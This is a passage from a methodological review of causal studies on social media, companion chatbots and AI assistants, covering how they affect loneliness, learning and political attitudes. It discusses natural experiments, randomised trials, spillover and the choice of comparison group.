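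Braghieri and colleagues replied to Eckles that leaving out the first group could make the effect look too small, because its students seemed more vulnerable and had used Facebook the longest. Eckles accepted that this might matter for the size of the effect but was more worried about whether the comparison was valid. There is some evidence that it was. The groups did not clearly diverge before Facebook arrived, although those estimates are imprecise, and allowing each group its own steady trend reduced the effect only to 0.077 SD. On balance, the study makes it more likely than not that early Facebook did some harm to students. It is much weaker evidence about recommendation systems, because Facebook in those years had profiles and lists of friends but no feed.

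### Bans on AI-written answers

A rule that starts at different times in different places can serve the same purpose as a staggered arrival. Stack Exchange is a network of nearly 180 websites where volunteers answer questions. Within about four months of ChatGPT's release, 18 of these sites had banned AI-written answers. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) matched 15 of them with 85 similar sites that had no ban and compared their activity up to April 2023.

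The outcomes are measured across the whole community. They include the number of questions people ask each week and the share that get an answer within eight hours that the asker accepts. They also capture ambient exposure, for instance if members who never use a chatbot wait longer for help.

After a ban, people asked about 13% more questions, but the share with a timely accepted answer fell by 3.3 percentage points, from an average of around 16%. The number of answers per question did not change. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology.

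| Communities | Method | Change in weekly questions (95% range) | Change in timely accepted answers, percentage points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Standard | +13% (4 to 22%) | −3.3 (−6.2 to −0.4) |
| All | Newer | +7% (−7 to 21%) | −2.3 (−8.6 to 4.0) |
| Outside science and technology | Standard | +22% (13 to 31%) | −6.7 (−11.6 to −1.8) |
| Outside science and technology | Newer | +17% (1 to 33%) | −11.4 (−21.2 to −1.6) |

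The newer method addresses a problem with the standard analysis when groups start at different times. The standard analysis compares communities that are just introducing a ban partly with communities that already have one, which gives a misleading answer if the effect is still developing in the earlier communities. For Facebook, newer methods showed a growing harm that the standard one had partly hidden. For Stack Exchange, they show no clear effect across all communities combined. The results outside science and technology remain with the newer methods, but they come from fewer than 50 communities, only some of which had a ban.

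There is also reason to doubt that the loss of AI-written text explains the slower answers. Detection software flagged only 3.6% of the 230,000 answers as probably AI-written. If people accepted those as often as the others, removing them all would have cut the share of timely accepted answers by about 0.6 percentage points, far less than the 3.3-point drop. Either the software missed most AI answers or the bans slowed answers mainly in another way. Ma and colleagues found that people asked longer and more personal questions after a ban, which could also have slowed answers because such questions probably take longer to answer well.

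Moderators introduced the bans because they were worried about AI answers, so communities with a ban may already have been changing. Matching reduces this problem, but a typical community had only about five weeks of data before its ban, too little to reveal a slow trend. The study also can't show whether members were better or worse off, because a quick answer that the questioner accepts may still be wrong.

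### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the largest social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Because the rule applies to a whole age group at once, it might have been an excellent natural experiment for testing Haidt's argument that a teenager gains little by leaving social media while her friends remain.

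*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) studied adolescents' social media use before and after the rule took effect. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that the study followed 408 people aged 12 to 17, and that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, most often one that asked them to state their age or submit a photo. Between 15 and 19% had used a fake account, and up to 29% had used someone else's. Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds.

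*Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a newer evaluation with a similar result. Researchers surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or opened at least one, and their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small, and the two groups may differ for other reasons, but a large fall in use would probably have been visible.

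These studies test whether the rule works. Even if the researchers had also measured depression, the studies would reveal little about the effects of social media, because the rule has hardly changed teenagers' exposure to it. If teenagers' mental health were the same in 2027 as in 2025, social media might be harmless, or it might be harmful and still used by nearly all of them. The few who did leave are not a good test either, because their parents may be stricter than most and most of their friends stayed.

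Barnes and colleagues compared teenagers on either side of the age limit, much as economists compared children on either side of a cut-off for blood lead. This is a sensible way to measure whether the rule changed use, but less suitable for measuring harm, because 15- and 16-year-olds share classrooms and friends, so effects on one group would spill over to the other and shrink the difference between them.

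Three months is also too short to study a harm that might take years to appear or fade. eSafety's *Early days Early Insights* (2026), the Australian regulator's survey of children and their parents, covers the same early period. Later results may be more informative if enforcement improves. NPR's *Study finds Australia's social media ban for children has barely affected access* reports plans to double the penalties for platforms to the equivalent of nearly $70 million.

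### When a companion chatbot changes or disappears

Companies that run companion chatbots can change exposure much more abruptly than a law can. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from users, some of whom mourned it as a friend. Later that year, Character.AI barred people under 18 from open-ended chats.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, collected 30 such events and analysed 19 of them using about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from forums devoted to the products. Software classified each post or comment by whether its language suggested anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. For each event, the researchers used the previous 90 days to predict how the forum would have developed without the change, and compared the prediction with the next 14 days. In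 simplified form, their model is

*y*ₜ = *a* + *b* *t* + *θ* *D*ₜ + *ψ* *D*ₜ *t* + background

where *t* counts days from the event and *D*ₜ is 0 before it and 1 from that day on. The term *θ* is the immediate jump and *ψ* the change in trend afterwards. The background comes from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, which should reflect outside events such as a frightening news story.

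After a typical event, the odds that a post contained anxious language rose by 10.1%, and the odds of suicidal language by 11.5%. The range for suicidal language runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%. If 2% of posts had contained suicidal language before an event, about 2.2% would have contained it afterwards. Stress rose by 5.8% and then declined by about 0.4% a day relative to its earlier trend. At that rate, the increase would disappear in about two weeks. Suicidal and lonely language increased more when a company had removed something the relationship depended on than when it had made a lesser change.

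Part of this result follows from how Do and colleagues chose the events. They counted a change as a disruption only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly, except where users had lost their companion or their access to it altogether. It is therefore not very surprising that users' posts became more distressed. The study also measures posts rather than people, so if upset users write more after a change and contented users write less, the share of distressed posts will rise even if nobody's mental health has worsened.

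Even if the distress is real and many people are miserable when a company takes away their AI companion, their misery doesn't show either that the companion had made them unhealthily dependent or that it had been good for them and losing it was the harm. Imagine two people whose loneliness a researcher could measure from 0 to 10 in three situations.

| | If she had never used a companion | While using it | Just after losing it |
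|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Second person | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The companion lowered the first woman's loneliness by 2 points and raised the second's by 2, but a researcher who saw only the last two columns would find the same 3-point rise in both. People feel wretched when they give up cigarettes and also when a good friend moves away. Distress at withdrawal shows that someone was attached to a thing or relied on it. To know whether it helped or harmed her, a researcher needs the counterfactual in the first column.

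A product may have harmed people even if they feel no better after they stop using it. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, distinguishes the effect of joining social media from the effect of quitting it after years of use. He gives the example of a girl who started young and learned to compare herself constantly with other people. If she keeps that habit long after closing her account, quitting for three weeks would do little for her, even though joining had harmed her. The same could be true of someone who lost touch with her friends during two years of using a companion chatbot, because removing the chatbot would not restore those friendships.

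A longer follow-up would separate the immediate effect of a removal from its lasting effect, but it would still measure the effect of stopping. The effect of starting is easier to see in people who have not yet begun. In Australia, those are the children who were nine or ten when the age limit took effect, and they will be useful for comparison only if the rule keeps them off the platforms.

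## Randomised trials of chatbots and AI assistance

Researchers can run a randomised trial, randomly assigning some people to use a chatbot, instead of waiting for a company or government to change people's exposure. With a thousand participants, the two groups will have roughly equal numbers of recently divorced people, and will be similarly balanced on any other trait, including those that nobody measured. This removes confounding, apart from chance imbalances that shrink as the trial grows. It also removes reverse causation, because the assignment does not depend on how lonely anyone feels.

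Randomisation makes the groups comparable only at the start, and drop-out can bias the results after that, as it can in a cohort study. Most trials also last only a few weeks, which is too short to detect a harm that takes years to develop. The setting is artificial, and someone paid to chat for ten minutes a day may react differently from someone who opens a companion app after a quarrel. Participants usually know which group they are in, which can affect their answers. Trials that randomise individuals also provide little evidence about what happens when all their friends use chatbots too.

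### Five levels of friendliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a friendlier chatbot makes people more attached to it and whether it benefits them. They recruited 3,534 British adults for two trials. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

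The researchers controlled the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal signals. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and randomly assigned each participant to one of the five resulting versions. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. At 1 it joked, displayed emotion and claimed to have personal experiences. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British government policy.

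For their main results, Kirk and colleagues compared the two warm versions with the two cold ones. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, on a scale of 0 to 100, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people became more attached to the warm versions. Each week they rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, and this separation distress rating was about 6 points higher with a warm chatbot. It rose over the month in every group, mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

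Kirk and colleagues liken their results to habits in which people want something more while enjoying it less. They count 23% of participants as fitting this pattern, with one additional case for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. This is a reason for concern, but sadness at the end of a month of conversations is not an illness, and people also miss things that are good for them.

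The questionnaires on mental health are more informative about harm. After four weeks, emotional health (a combination of depression, anxiety and general well-being) differed between the warm and cold groups by 0.00 SD, with a 95% range from −0.05 to 0.05. Social health, which combines loneliness and contact with others, differed by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). The range for emotional health is narrow enough that the trial would probably have detected a harm of 0.085 SD, which is what Braghieri and colleagues estimated for Facebook's arrival at colleges. Drop-out is unlikely to have hidden a harm, because about 90% of participants finished and the researchers found no difference in drop-out between the groups. But everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the result shows only that the chatbot's warmth made little difference over four weeks, not whether using a chatbot at all had an effect.

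### What a dose-response curve can reveal

A dose-response curve shows how an outcome changes as the amount of exposure increases. With five levels of friendliness, Kirk and colleagues could fit a curve of the form

outcome = *a* + *b*₁*λ* + *b*₂*λ*² + *b*₃*λ*³

where *λ* is the multiplier. For attachment and for how much people liked the chatbot, *b*₁ was positive and the other two coefficients were negative, so the curve rises and then bends down. The peak was at the moderately warm level, 0.5.

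If *b*₁ were 4 and *b*₂ and *b*₃ were both −2, the five versions would score as follows relative to the ordinary chatbot.

| Multiplier | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attachment | −4 | −2.25 | 0 | +1.25 | 0 |

Researchers who compared only the ordinary chatbot with the warmest one would find no difference and might conclude that warmth has no effect on attachment. Intermediate warmth matters in practice because the typical model released in 2025 was, by Kirk and colleagues' estimate, about as warm as their chatbot at a multiplier of 0.28. But they tested only five levels, so the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

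The "dose" in this curve is warmth. Everyone in the four-week trial had the same schedule of conversations, so the curve can't show whether two hours of conversation a day is worse than ten minutes.

Kirk and colleagues studied the amount of use by comparing their month-long trial with their single-session trial. The odds of choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot were about twice as high after a month of use as after one session (odds ratio 2.02). Among people who discussed policy, emotional health was 0.09 SD better in the month-long trial, but the published range of 0.08 to 0.25 is not centred on that figure, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. Among those who discussed emotional matters, there was no clear difference.

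These comparisons are not causal, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not randomly assign people to the two trials. Both groups came from the same recruitment website, but people who sign up for 21 sessions may have more free time or more interest in AI than people who sign up for one. Adjusting for earlier mental health helps only as much as it does in a cohort study. A month of regular paid tasks might also improve someone's mood, whatever the tasks are. To find the effect of repeated use, the researchers would have had to recruit everyone for the same trial and then randomly assign each person to one session or 21.

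The comparison between topics within the month-long trial is causal. People who discussed emotional matters ended with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed policy (−0.11 to −0.01). Emotional conversations might have slightly worsened emotional health, or policy conversations might have slightly improved it.

### Replika, word games and voices

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 Americans spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The games are a sensible comparison because both groups had a daily routine, typed on a screen and received the same pay, so any difference between the groups should come from the companionship.

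The researchers found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. People using the chatbot reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale at the end of the first week), but not after three. Replika may have briefly made people want company, or the difference may be due to chance, since the researchers compared five outcomes at several points in time. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot.

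The trial had 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, so it could easily have missed a real effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting a harm of about 0.45 SD, which is more than twice the 0.2 SD that would already be serious across a large population. "No overall effect" therefore means that three weeks of Replika probably did not have a very large effect on the average participant.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a much larger trial with no such comparison group. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, which differed in whether participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more expressive one, and in whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Loneliness fell slightly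 during the trial, but because every group used ChatGPT, the researchers could not separate its effect from that of holidays or the time of year.

Their best-known result is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end and saw less of other people. Participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes, so this result is not randomised, and someone having a lonely month may well talk for longer. The association is also small. One standard deviation more daily use was associated with 0.03 points more loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.04 SD.

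Even the comparison between voice and text is open to doubt. People who spoke to the chatbot were slightly less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04 points, after adjustment for time spent. But using voice changed the time spent, which rose from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for it is the same mistake as adjusting for school completion when studying lead and crime, and it can bring back the confounding that random assignment had removed. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study, so the results describe people who were willing to talk to a chatbot nearly every day for a month.

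### Taking assistants away

Trials that give people a chatbot are best suited to new users, who are becoming harder to find. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). A browser extension blocked more than thirty services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

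Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that gave up AI for the full two weeks (95% range roughly −0.19 to −0.01). This group also reported seeing more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Giving up AI had no clear effect on mood or general well-being. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had been asking ChatGPT for things they would otherwise have asked a relative or colleague for, such as a recipe. In about 8% of written comments, participants said they had turned to other people in this way.

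In the one-day group, 74% of people completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn $80 for complying and the one-day group less than $6. The extra people who stayed make up about one in seven of the two-week group's finishers. They could produce a gap of 0.10 SD on their own only if their loneliness fell by about 0.7 SD more than everyone else's. That is a lot for two weeks, so drop-out alone probably does not explain the result.

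Participants' expectations are a more serious worry. Everyone knew how long they had given up AI, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. At the follow-up, the two-week group said they were using AI much less than the others, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no clear difference. If people overstated how much they had cut down, they may also have overstated how much less lonely they felt.

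The trial also measures the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of starting. Still, it is the best evidence so far that ordinary assistants, not just companions, can slightly increase loneliness. The table compares the four trials and shows which effects each could have missed, using the same standard as above (an 80% chance of detection).

| Trial | What the lots decided | Main difference | What the trial could have missed |
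|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot, four weeks | Emotional health 0.00 SD, social health 0.04 SD | Effects below 0.07–0.09 SD, and any effect that warm and cold chatbots share |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and topic, four weeks | Loneliness about 0.05 SD lower with voice | Any effect that all the versions share, however large |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games, three weeks | No clear difference in loneliness | Effects below about 0.45 SD |
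| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower after two weeks | Effects below about 0.13 SD |

### Compared with what?

These trials use different comparison groups, so they answer different questions. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Ben Tappin, 2026) argues that the choice of comparison can determine whether a chatbot appears harmful or helpful. Its clearest example is an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell about as much after talking to the chatbot as after talking to the stranger, but did not fall after watching YouTube or sitting alone. The experiment did not include time with a friend.

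Suppose an evening with a friend lowers loneliness by 2 points on some scale, an evening with a chatbot or a stranger lowers it by 1, and an evening of videos has no effect. Compared with videos, the chatbot lowers loneliness by 1 point. Compared with the stranger, it makes no difference, and compared with the friend, it leaves the person 1 point lonelier. The same chatbot's effect on a whole population therefore depends on what it replaces. If three-quarters of chatbot evenings replace videos and a quarter replace friends, the chatbot lowers loneliness by half a point on average. If the proportions are reversed, it raises loneliness by half a point.

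The same problem affects studies of what people know. Tappin describes experiments in which people researched crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, researched them with an ordinary web search, or did no research. ChatGPT users had more accurate beliefs afterwards than people who did no research, but did no better than people who searched the web. Chatbots had mixed results compared with material written by experts, and sometimes did worse.

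In medicine, the choice of comparison group can make a treatment look better than it is. Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a four-week trial, but the comparison group were on a waiting list for it, and waiting for help can itself make people feel worse. Tappin accepts that a waiting list may be the right comparison for someone who would otherwise wait months for a therapist, but it does not show that Therabot is as good as a therapist.

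He argues that the effect of chatbots on society should be judged against whatever people would otherwise have done. The trial by Zhao and colleagues is strong in this respect, because participants who gave up AI chose for themselves what to do instead. But their choices may not hold for longer periods. Someone might ring her sister for advice during a two-week ban, but search the web if the ban lasted a year.

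### Practising with AI and working without it

Trials of learning usually compare students who practise with AI to students who practise without it, then test both groups without AI. Bastani and colleagues published one such trial, run in Turkish high schools, in 2025. Rismanchian and colleagues report that roughly 1,000 students practised mathematics with either unrestricted access to GPT-4 or no access. Students with GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in the later exam, which they took without it. These are relative differences, so if the control group had averaged 60 marks in the exam, the GPT-4 group would have averaged about 50.

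Bastani and colleagues also tested a version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of full solutions. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), these hints largely removed the loss.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern in adults after sessions of about 15 minutes. In three experiments, participants solved problems with or without a GPT-5-based assistant that had the answers ready. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. The solve rate is the share of those three problems that people got right, and the skip rate is the share they did not attempt.

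| Experiment | People analysed | Solve rate, AI group | Solve rate, control group | Skip rate, AI group | Skip rate, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Exclusions made after randomisation undermined the first experiment. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who could not do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the control group lost many more of its weakest members. Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with a test before the AI appeared. The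 gap in solve rates shrank from 0.17 to 0.06, which suggests that much of the original gap came from the exclusions. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, and the reading experiment, which also used an earlier test, found a gap of 0.13.

In all three experiments, the number of extra problems skipped was about half the gap in problems solved. If people could have solved every problem they skipped, up to half of the loss would reflect a lack of effort rather than ability. Participants also had little reason to try hard, because their pay did not depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that after a few minutes of getting instant answers, people find working alone more trouble than they did before.

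### Trials in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 students at an American college 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 0.28 SD higher (63.5% correct, compared with 56.3%). A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.068).

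The immediate gain may be somewhat overestimated, because students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test. Without the students who admitted this, the gain falls to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating on that test does not explain the later advantage.

The college trial conflicts with Liu and colleagues less than it appears to. Liu's participants already knew how to do fractions, and those without AI spent the session practising what the test required. Participants whose assistant supplied the answers missed that practice. The college students knew little about their subject, and those without AI studied by reading and searching the web. Most of those who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. All the students had 35 minutes, so AI could not shorten their studying as it can shorten homework.

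Across 14 other trials that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, access to AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 SD (95% range 0.08 to 0.29). That average combines very different comparisons. Some trials tested specially designed AI tutors instead of ordinary chatbots, and some compared AI with note-taking or human tutors. The average is good evidence that AI can help people learn, but it does not show that a pupil who uses an ordinary chatbot for homework will gain 0.19 SD.

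How well people do later seems to depend a lot on whether they ask AI for explanations or for answers, but the simplest evidence for this is weak because people choose how to use AI. In the second fractions experiment, people who asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints, but less motivated people may be more likely to ask for answers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation, because it randomised the cost of asking for help but not who asked. People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked.

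Better evidence comes from six experiments in which researchers randomly chose some learners to be steered towards using the same AI as a tutor, for example by having it withhold answers. Contractor and Reyes report that this raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four of the experiments and made no clear difference in the other two.

### A lower score or a lasting loss

A person who scores low a few minutes after losing access to an AI assistant may be annoyed and not trying, or may never have learned the material because the assistant did the work. She has lost an ability only if she could do the task before she began using AI and still cannot do it after time to readjust.

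Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they could not tell whether the effect would last a day. A few trials tested people later. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI did better on a programming task (0.89 against 0.69) but worse on a quiz about it straight afterwards (0.41 against 0.53). Two days later the scores were 0.39 and 0.52. Since the gap hardly changed, a passing drop in effort is an unlikely explanation. But the quiz covered work the students had just submitted, and one question asked them to recall a line of their own code. The lower scores therefore show that students with AI learned less about that piece of work, but not that they became worse programmers.

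*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. In another trial, of 117 people, Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved participants' essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. The results differ, but a shortfall in learning can last for weeks in some circumstances.

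Missed learning may be serious enough for children, because a pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. For adults, the usual fear is losing skills they already have, which these trials hardly test. An accountant who has written her own reports for ten years might leave them to an AI assistant for two. If she writes badly on her first morning without it but returns to her old standard within a week, she was out of practice. To find a lasting decline, researchers would have to measure her skill before the two years and again after that week, and compare her with accountants who kept writing their own reports.

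## Experiments on recommendation feeds and the problem of spillover

A trial that randomly assigns individuals shows what happens when one person changes and everyone around them stays the same. This works well for testing whether an accountant's writing gets worse, but less well for a recommendation system, because a feed influences what people post as well as what they read. If a feed rewards angry posts, people will probably write more of them, and someone who deletes the app still lives among people who use it.

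This is another case of interference. Parikh and colleagues point out that what one user does can change what the algorithm shows to her friends, so her personal exposure becomes ambient exposure for them. In its simplest form,

*Y* = *a* + *δ* *z* + *γ* *s*

where *Y* is a person's well-being, *z* is 1 if she uses the platform and 0 if she does not, and *s* is the share of people around her who use it. The direct effect of her own use is *δ*, and *γ* is the spillover from everyone else's use. A trial that removes a few hundred people from a platform with millions of users changes *z* for those people but leaves *s* almost unchanged, so it measures only *δ*. Closing the platform would change both.

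Suppose that every teenager in a town uses a platform, and that it lowers their well-being by 0.10 SD entirely through changed social norms. For example, they judge one another's looks more harshly and stop visiting each other at home. Then *δ* is 0 and *γ* is −0.10. If researchers randomly remove one girl from the platform, she still goes to school with the others, so her well-being stays 0.10 SD lower than it would be if the platform did not exist. Teenagers who keep their accounts are worse off by the same amount, so the trial finds no difference between the two groups. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but the estimate would still be zero.

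Spillover can also make an effect look too large. If a new ranking moves the posts of half the users above everyone else's, that half might gain five likes a day and the other half lose five. A trial would show a difference of ten likes a day, although giving everyone the new ranking would change nothing.

### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Among roughly 1,700 participants, those who deactivated reported well-being about 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who did not. They also spent more time with friends and family and became less polarised on political issues, but they knew less about the news.

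*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial about 20 times larger, run before the 2020 presidential election with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. The trial recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% were offered $150 to stay away for six weeks. The others were offered $25 to stay away for the first week only, so the trial measures the effect of five additional weeks.

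An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD among people who left Instagram. Only the Facebook result remained statistically significant after Allcott and colleagues corrected for testing 61 outcomes. When they analysed the same data without using the random assignment, as most earlier studies of social media had to, their estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions.

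Phone records show that other apps took up all the time people saved by leaving Instagram and most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook. The trial therefore mainly compares using these platforms with using other apps. It also misses most of the spillover, because participants' friends kept their accounts. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the effects could differ if many users left at once.

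The improvement is consistent with similar trials. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* pools a trial during the 2022 French presidential election with earlier ones and finds an average improvement of 0.05 SD. Braghieri and colleagues' estimate of the harm from Facebook's arrival at colleges is larger, at 0.085 SD. Spillover could explain the difference, but Facebook and its users had also changed a great deal by 2020.

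Asking people to cut down has worked less well. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on four experiments with more than 870 young adults. Participants told to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day had no better mental health than the others. Most of them exceeded the limit, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if people kept to it.

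### Facebook's feed during the 2020 election

The same partnership between Meta and outside academics tested changes to the feed itself. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People with the new feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers found little sign that their political attitudes had changed over three months. In a second trial, summarised by Princeton SPIA (2023), they removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. These users saw much less political news, but their attitudes did not detectably change either.

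In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. For the median American user, 50.4% of the feed came from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% came from the other side. In a trial with 23,377 people, the researchers reduced the average like-minded share to 36.2% in the treatment group, compared with 53.7% in the control group. After up to three months, they found no effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party.

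The researchers call these estimates precise because they could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more. That is enough to reject the idea that like-minded content was quickly turning people into extremists, but a diffuse harm of 0.10 SD, as in the example of the town, could have gone undetected. Politics also made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, which limits how much any ranking could change political attitudes in three months.

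### The emergency changes

After the November 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. The trial by Guess and colleagues ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the ordinary feed, which they used as the control, changed during the trial.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate set of Facebook data and found that untrustworthy sources' share of all news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with Facebook's algorithm than with the newest-first feed. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may have caused a considerable part of that difference, and that readers could wrongly conclude that the normal algorithm protects people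 from misinformation.

As a rough estimate, if the emergency changes lowered the untrustworthy share under Facebook's algorithm by 24% throughout the trial, the algorithm would have reduced untrustworthy content by about 22% without them, instead of 41%. With the share in the newest-first feed set at 100, the share under the algorithm was 59.1, and it would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78, without the changes. The true correction could be smaller, because the changes came partway through the trial. It is also uncertain because the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently, and Bagchi and colleagues accept that a surge of false stories around the election may have affected their estimate.

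According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the original researchers stood by their conclusions. They replied that they had compared their feed with the algorithm in use at the time and had warned that a different algorithm could give different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency changes. Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the project, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

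The random assignment was still sound, so the trial correctly compares the newest-first feed with the feed that Facebook used that autumn. It is harder to tell from the trial whether the normal algorithm makes people more polarised. If it does so by promoting untrustworthy news, the emergency changes removed some of that harm from the comparison group during the trial. These changes probably also affected people with the newest-first feed, because their friends were seeing less untrustworthy news and so had less of it to pass on.

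### Re-ranking feeds without the company's help

Researchers no longer need a platform's permission to test a different feed, because a browser extension can reorder posts after they leave the company's servers. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used such an extension on X, formerly Twitter, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), and Science published the study in 2025. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of content, such as hostility towards the other party or support for political violence. The extension moved posts with at least four of these kinds down the feed for some participants and added more such posts for others.

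The trial included 1,256 people and lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw less of the hostile content ended 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group (95% range 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but did not clearly differ in the survey after the trial. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth with about three years of rising hostility in the United States. That comparison gives too much weight to a one-week trial, because nobody knows whether the change lasted.

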